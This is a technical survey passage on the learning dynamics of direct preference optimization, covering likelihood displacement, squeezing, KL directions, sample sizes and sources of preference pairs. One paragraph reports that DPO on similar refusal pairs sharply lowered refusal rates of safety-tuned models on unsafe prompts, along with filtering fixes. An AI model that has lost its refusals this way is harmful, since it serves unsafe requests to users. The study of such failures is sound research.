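h moves by                   s * ( W_preferred - W_rejected )
score of token z changes by  s * W_z . ( W_preferred - W_rejected )
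```

Imagine that the unembeddings have one dimension, which measures how negative an answer is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and -1 for "Yes". Moving from "Never" towards "No" means moving in the affirmative direction, and "Yes" lies further along it. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, a step with s = 1 gives 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to about 46, so the loss falls, but "No" has lost more than a third of its probability. (The example moves only the hidden vector. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which on its own raises "No" and lowers "Never".)

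This result fits poorly with the mode-seeking argument. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred token was the mode before DPO began, with an average probability of at least 0.65 in every row of the table. DPO moved probability away from it, which is the reverse of squeezing. Other tokens gained probability because of the direction of their unembeddings, and could do so even if they started with little.

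### Similar pairs and longer responses

With longer responses, the hidden vectors at all the positions matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score for predicting displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one:

```
CHES = H_w . H_l  -  |H_w|^2
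```

This has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, under which the preferred response's probability falls if g_w . g_l exceeds |g_w|^2, but it uses hidden vectors in place of gradients. It takes much less compute, since it needs only one forward pass over the data.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The probability of the preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell more as the score increased, with no exceptions to the order. Pal and colleagues had suggested that such falls are likely when few edits separate the two responses, but the number of edits did not predict them. So the similarity that matters is in the model's internal representation, where two responses with different wording can still be close.

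The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Because the models refused so often, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts.

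If every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant response, the tilted optimum pi* must refuse at least as often as the reference. These policies therefore moved away from what pi* favors when they shifted probability away from refusals, their own most common type of answer. Neither "mode-seeking" nor "mass-covering" describes this shift. The pairs were also sampled from the models themselves, which Ren and Sutherland expect to reduce squeezing, but this did not prevent displacement.

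Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented it, but training on the selected pairs raised refusal rates more.

### Probability that goes to neither response

Another small experiment shows probability going to outputs that started out unlikely. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) built a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. The first eight each started with a probability of 0.12, which leaves about 0.02 for each of the two unseen responses. Early in training, the probability of the preferred responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. Later the preferred responses also lost probability, and the unseen ones gained it. Squeezing alone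 would have favored the responses that were already likely.

Yan and colleagues explain this with the derivatives of the loss. As the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, the derivative with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks to zero. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing the rejected response.

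The calculation is correct, but a network doesn't adjust probabilities directly. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability. Both derivatives then have the same size, beta * w, so the imbalance comes from the choice of variable. Their third step, in which the probabilities of both responses fall together because the responses share tokens and patterns, is closer to Razin and colleagues' explanation and doesn't depend on the first two.

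### How general the fall is

DPO doesn't always lower the likelihood of the preferred response. Tajwar and colleagues saw the likelihoods of both responses fall when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, but saw that of the preferred response rise when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The two runs differ in both model and data, so comparing them can't show which made the difference. Tajwar and colleagues suggested limited capacity as a cause of the fall, and a larger model might have more room to separate the two responses. But the single-prompt experiments are evidence that the fall can happen without limited capacity, since a model with 8 billion parameters has ample room to learn one token.

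The effect of an update also depends on how many examples it contains. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a step on one pair with a step on a whole batch. A step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely affected unrelated text. In a batch, the updates from different pairs affected one another, which the paper proposes as a possible cause of displacement. This is compatible with the results of Razin and colleagues, who found that a single pair can cause displacement if its responses are similar and that additional pairs can make it worse.

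*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that where the probability goes depends on conditions. It tracks the preferred response and one other response, y*, and assumes that the changes in all the rest roughly cancel out. Under that assumption, probability from the rejected response can flow to y* if y* was initially more likely than the preferred response, or if its gradient is better aligned with the update. The first condition resembles squeezing, and the second resembles the geometry behind displacement. The assumption is strong, though, because the remaining responses can lose a lot of probability in a single softmax.

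### When the downward push does harm

More recent work mostly keeps the negative gradient and tries to limit it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses is a normal part of learning from preferences and becomes harmful mainly once those responses are extremely unlikely. Its method therefore weakens the negative gradient on those responses. The paper also warns against judging a method by its margin, since a method that preserves the preferred response's probability can have a smaller margin without making the rejected response much more likely.

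*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images and text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, and finds that the factor w often doesn't shrink their gradients enough. If these papers are right, squeezing occurs with particular pairs and late in training, and isn't a constant property of the DPO loss.

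Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that an f-divergence can resist displacement only if the function f(t) has its minimum at t = 1 or above. DPO's usual penalty uses t * log t, which doesn't meet this condition because its minimum is at about 0.37. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in its experiments. The proof doesn't show that the condition is sufficient. It also covers only optimal solutions, so it doesn't establish whether squeezing will occur during a given training run.

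In the probing experiments in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, the negative part pushed the model away from its eventual responses to unfamiliar prompts early in training, and the positive part did the same later. This complicates the view that the negative part steadily drives the model towards its final answers. The paper suggests that the negative part may help DPO generalize better than supervised training does.

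## How the number of samples changes the answer

Developers can collect more preference data by comparing more responses to each prompt at once, collecting more labels for each pair, or adding more prompts. A typical dataset has many prompts but only two responses per prompt and one label per pair. Having many prompts doesn't necessarily make up for having so few responses and labels, and these two shortages change the trained policy differently.

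### Candidates per prompt

The forward-KL theorem of Ji and colleagues describes the limit in which K, the number of candidates per prompt, goes to infinity. To judge how large K must be in practice, it helps to recognize the method behind the proof. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. Here the samples come from the reference, and each counts in proportion to how much more likely pi* makes it. Since Z is unknown, the weights are divided by their own sum:

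```
average of f over pi*  is roughly  sum over i of weight(i) * f(y_i)

weight(i) = exp(r(y_i)/beta) / sum over j of exp(r(y_j)/beta)
```

These weights are the soft labels in the K-candidate loss when beta_r = beta. The loss can therefore approximate KL(pi* || policy) only if K draws from the reference represent pi* well.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions accurate importance sampling takes about exp(KL(target || sampling distribution)) draws. For DPO, that means a K on the order of exp(KL(pi* || pi_ref)). Suppose that pi* is the reference restricted to a set of excellent responses, which the reference produces once in 22,000 attempts. The divergence is then log 22,000, or 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and a developer needs about 22,000 draws to find one such response. Ordinary DPO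 uses two draws. Ji and colleagues tried K = 4 and K = 8, and 8 draws are enough for a divergence of only about 2.1 nats.

The theorem allows some slack in the exponent, depending on how much log(pi*/pi_ref) varies among responses from pi*. If rewards under the reference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45 and beta is 0.1, the divergence is about 10 nats and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5. The estimate of 22,000 candidates could then be off by a factor of about 90 in either direction, but even the low end, about 250, is far more than two. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a lower bound of the same exponential order.

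Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a bound for the case of too few draws. In the bell-curve example, it implies that at most 1% of pairs contain a response from a region that holds about 85% of pi*'s probability. Longer responses make this worse because divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 400. A divergence of 20 nats would require about 485 million candidates.

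More prompts or more candidate sets reduce the noise in these estimates, but they don't remove the bias from a small K. The example with five answer lengths shows this bias. We use the version with beta = 1 in which users prefer the shortest answer to the longest three times out of four, and we assume unlimited candidate sets. The policy still has one adjustable number, p, which is 0.5 for the reference.

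| Candidates per prompt (K) | Best p |
|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary DPO) | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited (forward-KL fit) | 0.29 |

Here KL(pi* || pi_ref) is 1.52, so the rule suggests about 5 candidates, but even 16 bring p only a little over halfway to its limit. This is partly because each of the target's two peaks has only a 1 in 16 chance of being drawn from the reference. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for estimating the probability of one part of the target with small relative error, which gives a sample size of about 16 for the longest answer alone. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that their bounds are more precise than exp(KL) because they also depend on the spread of the log-ratio. Covering a small or rare peak can take many more candidates than the average over the whole target suggests.

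*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* also mentions an alternative to drawing more samples, which is to temper the target so that it is closer to the sampling distribution. Ordinary DPO already does something like this, since human labels correspond to a milder target than pi*. In the bell-curve example, that target is only 0.1 nats from the reference, so pairs can come close to the limit. But that limit concerns the blended policy, so when beta is small, it is hard to keep K manageable and also have a forward KL that applies to the policy that generates the answers.

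The number of samples, K, affects the claim about which policy training reaches when the policy class is restricted. If the class contains pi*, pairs are enough to reach it, provided that they link all the responses and the labels give the true preference rates.

### Labels per pair

Those rates are hard to estimate from a few labels. Suppose that 73% of people prefer y1 to y2, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If five people label the pair, they all agree about 21% of the time, which makes the observed rate either 100% or 0%. With one label, the observed rate is always 100% or 0%, and 27% of the time the label favors y2, the less popular response.

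When all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss can lack a finite minimum in an unrestricted class. The loss for a pair is -log sigma(m), where m is the gap between the two implicit rewards, and it keeps falling as m grows. Other comparisons can limit m. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, with one label for each comparison, the loss has a finite minimum where all three implicit rewards are equal. But if a beats both b and c, the loss keeps falling as a's implicit reward rises above theirs. The same problem always occurs when a prompt has only one labelled pair.

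Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this a general criticism of DPO. They consider a family of objectives in which y comes from the policy and its opponent y' comes from a fixed distribution:

```
maximize  average of Psi( P(y beats y') )  -  beta * KL(policy || pi_ref)

optimum(y) proportional to
    pi_ref(y) * exp( average over y' of Psi( P(y beats y') ) / beta )
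```

Psi can be any non-decreasing function. Setting Psi(q) = log(q/(1-q)) gives the usual RLHF objective and DPO's optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function is infinite at q = 1, so if y always beats some opponent that the fixed distribution can produce, the exponent is infinite however large beta is, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the same formula and addresses this problem by estimating the preference term more cautiously.

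Azar and colleagues instead set Psi(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimization (IPO), has a squared loss with a finite target:

```
h     = log[ policy(y_w)/policy(y_l) ] - log[ pi_ref(y_w)/pi_ref(y_l) ]

L_IPO = average over the data of ( h - 1/(2*tau) )^2
```

Here tau plays the role of beta. The target follows from the formula for the optimum. If y_w always beats y_l and the opponent is equally likely to be either, the average win rate is 0.75 for y_w and 0.25 for y_l, counting a response against itself as a tie. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by tau gives the target, 1/(2*tau).

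The table compares the two losses on one pair, with beta and tau both 0.1 and no restriction on the policy. It shows the factor by which minimizing each loss multiplies the reference policy's odds of y1 against y2.

| Labels that favor y1 | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | No limit | 148 |
| 4 of 5 | About 1,050,000 | 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 73% of unlimited labels | About 22,000 | 10 |

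IPO doesn't recover the true preference from a single label either. It multiplies the odds by 148, whereas unlimited labels would give 10. The error is finite, though, so tau still matters. IPO also has a different optimum from DPO, which alone may make its policy more varied than pi*.

Some experiments support the criticism. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues found DPO prone to overfitting in a small synthetic problem where IPO avoided it. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested language models on number puzzles, DPO needed a larger beta to remain stable and limit overfitting, while IPO was much less sensitive to beta. Neither result isolates the effect of the number of labels per pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls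 the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either one, so both can still move far from the reference.

Label smoothing, which EXO already uses, is a simpler fix. It treats each label as wrong with some small probability e, which puts the minimum of DPO's loss at a gap of log((1-e)/e). The odds can still grow enormously because this gap is divided by beta. At beta = 0.1, smoothing DPO's labels with EXO's value of e = 0.001 allows the odds to grow by a factor of 10^30, and even e = 0.1 allows a factor of 3.5 billion. Getting the correct factor of 22,000 would require setting e to 0.27, the actual rate of disagreement, which varies from pair to pair. If labels are plentiful, smoothing makes the result worse. For example, e = 0.1 would reduce the correct factor to about 2,300.

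Single labels also weaken the mass-covering argument. The forward KL from a one-hot label to the model's prediction is

```
KL( (1, 0) || (q, 1-q) )  =  -log q
```

This target gives all its probability to the winner, so nothing in the loss keeps probability on the rejected response, even if 27% of people would have chosen it. Likewise, when someone picks one favorite from eight candidates, the other seven get a label of zero. With independent scores and enough training, the policy gives nearly all its probability to the winner. Its answers to that prompt are then less varied than those of pi*, even though the loss is a forward KL.

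A model that cannot memorize every label may avoid this. Suppose that 1,000 prompts, with one label each, pose nearly the same choice, and 730 of the labels favor the same kind of answer. A model that has to treat the prompts alike does best with a gap of 1, as it would with 1,000 labels for one pair. If the model can tell the prompts apart, however, it can push each gap in the direction of that prompt's label. The effect of single labels therefore depends on the number of prompts and the model's capacity.

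### Prompts and model capacity

Adding prompts can also have a less welcome effect. Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of prompts in an artificial task with single-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100 tokens. They trained a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters. For each prompt, they drew ten responses from the reference, scored them with a known reward function and formed every pair in which one response scored higher, up to 45 pairs per prompt. Each run lasted 100 gradient steps with tau = 0.05 and was repeated with five random seeds. The method was IPO, according to the text and appendix, although the plot's caption labels it DPO.

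With few prompts, training made the preferred responses more likely than they were under the reference model and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, the preferred responses also became less likely, and responses outside the training data became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of data relative to the model's capacity.

Noisy labels can't explain the fall, because the reward function determined every label, and an infinite margin target can't explain it either, because IPO's target is finite. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. The number of gradient steps stayed at 100, so a larger dataset also meant less training per prompt, and updates for different prompts could interfere with one another through the shared parameters. In Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments, the preferred response lost probability even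 without competition from other prompts.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which restricting the policy class is enough to make DPO select a policy that gives every response in the preference data a lower probability than the reference does. In a restricted class, fitting the observed responses also changes the implicit rewards of unseen ones, so DPO can wrongly rate an unseen response as very good. According to the paper, a large beta prevents this kind of overfitting but introduces a large bias.

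The number of prompts affects where the removed probability goes. With few prompts, the policy may concentrate on the winners it was trained on, which resembles mode-seeking if those winners are also peaks of pi*. With many prompts, the probability may spread to unseen responses, but this is mass-covering only if pi* gives those responses high probability. We can't infer the direction of KL from either pattern.

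### What early stopping does

When a pair has one label and no finite minimum, the length of training determines the gap. With independent scores and small gradient steps, the gap m after t steps satisfies

```
m + exp(m)  =  1 + 2 * eta * beta^2 * t
```

where eta is the learning rate. Measure training in units of 1/(2 * eta * beta^2) steps. The gap reaches 1 after 2.7 units, 3 after 22 and 5 after 152, so it never stops growing but soon slows down. A developer who stops at 2.7 units gets the right gap for a pair on which 73% of people agree with the label. Every other pair with one label has the same gap, however, including those on which people are almost evenly split and those on which 95% agree. Early stopping limits the concentration, but it cannot recover how strong each preference was.

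The effect of beta also depends on how long training runs. Under plain gradient descent, the log-odds between the two responses initially grow at a rate of eta * beta per step, so a larger beta moves the policy away from the reference faster at first. Over a long run, a smaller beta moves it further. Raising beta without changing the number of steps may therefore not keep the policy as close to the reference as the formula for pi* implies.

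In ordinary RLHF, unanimous labels cause the same problem for the reward model, which is trained with the same kind of logistic loss. But if this separate model underfits the labels, its rewards stay moderate, and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model when the policy is trained. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) cites Azar and colleagues for the view that this underfitting is an important source of regularization, which DPO loses by omitting the reward model. Stopping DPO early replaces some of that regularization.

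Early stopping does not make up for a small K. In the five-answer example with beta = 1, training on pairs barely moves the policy from the reference, and stopping sooner leaves it even further from the forward-KL fit. With beta = 0.1, a run that stops almost immediately ends very near the forward-KL fit, but only because that fit is close to the reference, where every run begins.

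## How the source of the pairs changes the answer

Even with unlimited labels, a developer has to choose which responses people compare. The pairs can come from the reference model, from the current policy as it trains, or from other models. If the policy class contains the tilted optimum pi*, every source whose comparisons link all the responses, directly or indirectly, leads to the same policy. If it doesn't, the final policy depends partly on the source, and some sources can even make DPO lower the probability of the best response.

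### A projection weighted by the comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues express this dependence exactly. DPO picks the policy in the class whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, and each pair counts as often as it appears in the data:

```
minimize over the policy class:

sum over pairs of  n(y,y') * KL( true preference || predicted preference )
```

Here n(y,y') is the number of comparisons between y and y', and both preferences are distributions over two outcomes. If some policy in the class can match every preference rate, all the terms can be zero and the weights have no effect. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair usually means a worse fit on another, and the weights determine the trade-off. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the measurements lie.

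Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Their rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The reference gives each a probability of 1/3, and the policy has one adjustable number, t:

```
policy(1), policy(2), policy(3)  proportional to  e^t, e^(-t), 1
```

Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are beta * t, -beta * t and 0. Raising response 1 relative to response 3 therefore lowers response 2 by the same amount, so no value of t can place both responses above response 3, as they should be.

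Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. People prefer response 1, so DPO makes t positive. This also lowers the probability of response 2, although 73% of the time people would choose it over response 1. The trained policy ranks these two responses in the wrong order, and its average reward is lower than the reference's. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited labels and exact minimization, so neither noise nor early stopping can explain the reversal.

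The paper's argument uses a linear approximation that is accurate when beta is large. In this family, the implicit rewards are exactly linear in t, so the reversal happens at any beta. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal happens when responses 1 and 3 are paired in more than about 65% of the comparisons between different responses. Drawing responses independently from the uniform reference would pair them in only a third of those comparisons. The example therefore needs a different source of pairs, even though the paper's general setup samples them from the reference.

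### The same example at beta = 1

We set beta to 1 to compare several pair sources with the two KL fits. The tilted optimum is then 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. In the table, "DPO" means the policy that training converges to with unlimited pairs and labels that match the true preference rates.

| | t | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.58 |
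| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Best by KL(pi* \|\| policy) | -0.68 | 0.146 | 0.566 | 0.288 | 1.28 |
| Best by KL(policy \|\| pi*) | -0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference | -0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| DPO, fresh pairs from the current policy | -0.87 | 0.111 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 1.36 |
| DPO, only responses 1 and 3 compared | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
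| DPO, only responses 1 and 2 compared | -0.5 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.20 |
| DPO, only responses 2 and 3 compared | -2 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 1.75 |

Even with infinitely many pairs, DPO reaches neither KL minimizer. It stops short of both when the pairs come from the reference, and ends between them when fresh pairs come from the current policy. If the number of candidates per prompt grew without limit, with all of them still drawn from the reference, t would move from -0.43 to the forward-KL value of -0.68, as the theorem of Ji and colleagues predicts for beta = 1.

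The three rows with a single pair are easy to check, because DPO matches the one reward gap in the data. Comparing only responses 2 and 3 requires a gap of 2 and gives t = -2. The policy then produces response 2 in 87% of samples, more often than pi* does. This concentration comes from the choice of pair, though it could look like mode-seeking from the outputs alone. The average reward is high, but the policy has moved too far from the reference, so the regularized objective J is 1.09, below the 1.15 of the reverse-KL fit.

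A developer could get any t between -2 and 1, including either KL minimizer, by mixing the pairs in suitable proportions. So in a restricted class, the loss function alone doesn't determine which divergence DPO comes closest to minimizing.

### Why current-policy pairs resemble reverse KL

The example reflects a general relationship. Let g(y) be the gradient of log policy(y), and let e(y) be the part of the reward that the policy has not yet learned:

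```
e(y) = r(y) - implicit reward of y
```

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive the gradient of the DPO loss for any pair source. In the present notation, the expected DPO step has the direction

```
average over pairs of
    [ sigma( r(y) - r(y') )  -  sigma( implicit gap between y and y' ) ]
    * beta * ( g(y) - g(y') )
```

When both gaps are small, sigma is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so the first bracket is about [e(y) - e(y')]/4. If y and y' are independent draws from the same distribution mu, the average of the product is twice a covariance:

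```
DPO step  is roughly  (beta/4) * average of [ e(y) - e(y') ] * [ g(y) - g(y') ]
                   =  (beta/2) * Cov_mu( e, g )
```

The covariance is positive for a parameter if increasing it tends to raise the responses whose rewards the policy most underestimates. The subscript matters because the same responses can have a different covariance under a different source. The two KL divergences give similar formulas, always with averages over the current policy:

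```
minimizing KL(policy || pi*):   (1/beta) * Cov_policy( e, g )

minimizing KL(pi* || policy):   Cov_policy( pi*/policy, g )
                                where pi*/policy is proportional to exp(e/beta)
```

If the current policy generates the pairs, mu is the policy, and the DPO step has the same direction as the reverse-KL step. Feng and colleagues obtain the same result by writing the gradient of J as an average over pairs from the policy. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a related form for the reverse KL over a finite set of candidates, in which each candidate's remaining gap is measured relative to the policy's average gap.

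The formula also clarifies the dispute about which responses rise first. If every response has its own score, the score of response z changes at a rate proportional to

```
mu(z) * ( e(z) - average of e under mu )
```

The reverse KL has the same expression with policy(z) in place of mu(z). When the policy generates its own pairs, it therefore learns slowly about rare responses under DPO, as it does under the reverse KL.

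For a fixed source, the approximate step descends the variance of e under mu. DPO then behaves like a least-squares fit of the reward, with each response weighted by how often the source produces it. The KL divergence between the policy and pi* doesn't have this form in general, in either direction, which explains why unlimited pairs from the reference policy don't lead to either minimizer in the example.

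### When the approximation fails

The slope of sigma falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.20 at a gap of 1 and about 0.10 at a gap of 2, so DPO understates large reward gaps relative to the covariance formula. The three-response example has gaps of up to 2, which is enough to make training on current-policy pairs stop at t = -0.87 instead of the reverse-KL value of -0.995. If the rewards were 0.1, 0.2 and 0, DPO on either source of pairs and both KL fits would end with t between -0.050 and -0.053.

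Small reward gaps also make the three methods agree at the start of training. The policy is then the reference and all the implicit rewards are zero, so e is the reward itself. With reference pairs, the initial directions are

```
DPO:                              roughly  (beta/2) * Cov_ref( r, g )
minimizing KL(policy || pi*):     exactly  (1/beta) * Cov_ref( r, g )
minimizing KL(pi* || policy):     roughly  (1/beta) * Cov_ref( r, g )
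```

The approximation for DPO holds only when the reward gaps are small compared with 1, while the one for the forward KL holds only when they are small compared with beta, because the forward KL's formula contains exp(r/beta). At beta = 0.1, an ordinary reward gap of 0.5 meets the first condition fairly well but badly violates the second.

When the three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and the reference is uniform, DPO on reference pairs and the reverse KL both begin by raising response 2, lowering response 3 at the same rate and leaving response 1 unchanged. At beta = 0.1, the forward KL also raises response 2, but it lowers responses 1 and 3 equally fast, because the target puts almost all its probability on response 2. So even with pairs from the reference, as the forward-KL theorem requires, DPO's first step can be closer to the reverse KL's than to the forward KL's.

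After that first step, the policy moves away from the reference. Covariances computed from a fixed set of reference pairs are still taken under the reference, while the reverse KL uses the policy's own probabilities. The two directions can then differ, unless the developer collects new pairs from the current policy.

Gopalan and colleagues study the related case where beta is so large that the best policy stays close to the reference. The parameter change that maximizes J is then Cov_ref(r, g) divided by beta and by the variance of g under the reference. In the three-response example, this gives t = -0.5/beta, compared with -0.43/beta for DPO on reference pairs. A large beta brings the policies close together, but it doesn't remove the curvature of sigma, which depends on the rewards.

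### Samplers that correct for the curve

Feng and colleagues try to remove this curvature by choosing different pairs. Their theoretical sampler sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. At other times, it draws one from the policy tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from the policy tilted towards low implicit reward. With the right proportions, the probability of a pair becomes proportional to

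```
policy(y) * policy(y') / slope of sigma at the implicit gap
```

Pairs with a large implicit gap have weaker gradients because sigma is flat there, but they also appear more often, which offsets the weakness. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of a suitably weighted DPO loss then equals the gradient of J, up to sign and a constant factor, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder is proportional to the average squared difference in e between two responses from the policy.

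This difference and the remainder can both go to zero in a class that contains pi*, but the difference may stay large in a restricted class. In the three-response example, the theoretical sampler settles at t = -0.73, which is farther from the reverse-KL minimizer than ordinary sampling from the policy, which settles at -0.87. The correction uses the slope at the policy's current gap, but the true gap may lie on a different part of the curve. At t = -0.73, the correction understates the remaining error between responses 2 and 3, which would push the policy further towards response 2, and overstates the errors on the other pairs, which hold it back. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees close agreement only when the remaining error is small.

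Shi and colleagues use almost the same correction for policies with independent scores. Their mixed sampler, which weights pairs by the policy's implicit gaps, reduces the error in each implicit reward gap much faster than uniform pairs do:

```
uniform pairs:   error after T steps is at most  0.588^T
mixed sampler:   error after T steps is at most  0.611^(2^T - 1)
```

After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. The correction cancels the part of the error that is linear in the previous error, and the remaining quadratic part soon becomes negligible. In this analysis, the policy converges to pi* with every source of pairs, so the sampler changes only how fast it converges. This guarantee does not cover the three-response policy, which cannot reach pi*.

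A lemma in the same paper relates the remaining error to both directions of KL. Rearranging it gives

```
KL(policy || pi*) + KL(pi* || policy)
    =  (1/beta) * ( average of e under pi*  -  average of e under policy )
```

One would estimate this sum by comparing the errors on responses from the target with those on responses from the policy. The lemma suggests why pairs from a source close to either the target or the policy can be useful, but it gives no reason to prefer one direction of KL.

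### What the sampler experiments found

For language models, Shi and colleagues generated pairs over three iterations and used the same reward model to label the pairs and score the results. Their practical version mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from combinations of the policy and the reference. The table gives the average reward and the win rate against the reference on test prompts from two datasets, averaged over three seeds.

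| Pair source | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | -1.37, 73.3% | 2.10, 79.0% |
| Current policy | -0.99, 78.3% | 3.13, 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | -0.90, 80.7% | 3.32, 84.4% |

Drawing pairs from the current policy instead of the reference produced over 80% of the mixed sampler's gain in average reward on both datasets. On Iterative-Prompt, the further gain from mixing was smaller than the variation between seeds. The theory maps both kinds of pairs to the same uniform sampler, with different distributions over the responses, so it explains the gain from mixing better than the larger gain from switching to the current policy. One possible explanation for the larger gain, based on the covariance formula, is that fresh pairs keep the update close to the gradient of J.

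Feng and colleagues tested their sampler on Llama-3.1-8B with beta = 0.1 and a reward model in place of human labellers. The practical version, PILAF, uses equal mixing proportions instead of the exact ones and approximates the tilted policies token by token. In an iterative run, all methods started from a model that had already completed one round of DPO. Ordinary sampling from the current policy ended with J at -13.68, and PILAF ended at -12.30. In a run that collected new pairs at every step, ordinary sampling ended at -7.11 and PILAF at -6.42.

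Dividing each gain in J by beta gives the reduction in the reverse KL, KL(policy || pi*), where pi* is the optimal policy for the labelling reward model. The gain of 1.38 in the iterative run is a reduction of about 14 nats per response, and the gain of 0.69 in the other run is a reduction of about 7. These gains don't determine the forward KL, so PILAF could have moved closer to pi* in reverse KL while covering less of pi*'s distribution.

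PILAF may also help a policy recover from a poor start. In another run, Feng and colleagues began with a model that had overfitted a fixed dataset from other sources. With ordinary sampling, its divergence from the reference grew quickly while the reward improved less and less. With PILAF, the divergence fluctuated at first but ended much lower, with a higher reward.

### How fast on-policy DPO converges

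In these runs the policy writes new pairs as it learns, a procedure called on-policy DPO. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze a simple version. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The policies have the form

```
policy(y)  proportional to  pi_ref(y) * exp( theta . phi(y) )
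```

where phi(y) is a fixed list of features of the response and theta contains the adjustable weights. The three-response example belongs to this family, with a single feature equal to 1, -1 and 0.

The proof depends on a feedback loop between the policy and its data. A large enough first batch gives a rough estimate of pi*. Responses sampled from the new policy provide more information about pi*, so the next batch of the same size gives a better estimate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until sampling noise dominates. If all pairs come from the original policy, more data still helps, but each new pair is no more informative than the first.

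Let C measure how poorly the original policy's responses represent the variation among responses from pi*, and let R limit the size of theta. To bring the error in theta down to epsilon, the number of pairs grows roughly as follows:

```
fixed pairs from the original policy:   C / epsilon^2
fresh pairs from each new policy:       the larger of  R^2 / epsilon^2

and  C * log(R / epsilon)
```

If C is 1,000, R is 5 and epsilon is 0.1, these expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. The actual bounds contain further factors, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. Both methods still need a first batch of about size C, because the original policy is the best policy available to sample from at the start.

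Under a slightly stronger assumption about how C shrinks near the target, Kim and colleagues also show that large batches of labels are most useful at the beginning, when the policy's responses provide little information, and at the end, when precision matters. They also propose adding pairs from a fixed distribution, which a developer can compute before training so that the data constrain every feature. Mixing this distribution equally with the current policy removes the dependence on C and requires only two rounds.

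These theorems assume that the policy class contains pi*. Kim and colleagues note that the bounds have an extra error term if it does not. In the three-response example, where the class excludes pi*, on-policy DPO stops at t = -0.87. More rounds cannot reduce KL(policy || pi*) below 0.157, although the best policy in the class achieves 0.155. When the class does contain pi*, the same bound on the convergence rate holds for forward and reverse KL, so fast convergence is compatible with DPO being either mode-seeking or mass-covering.

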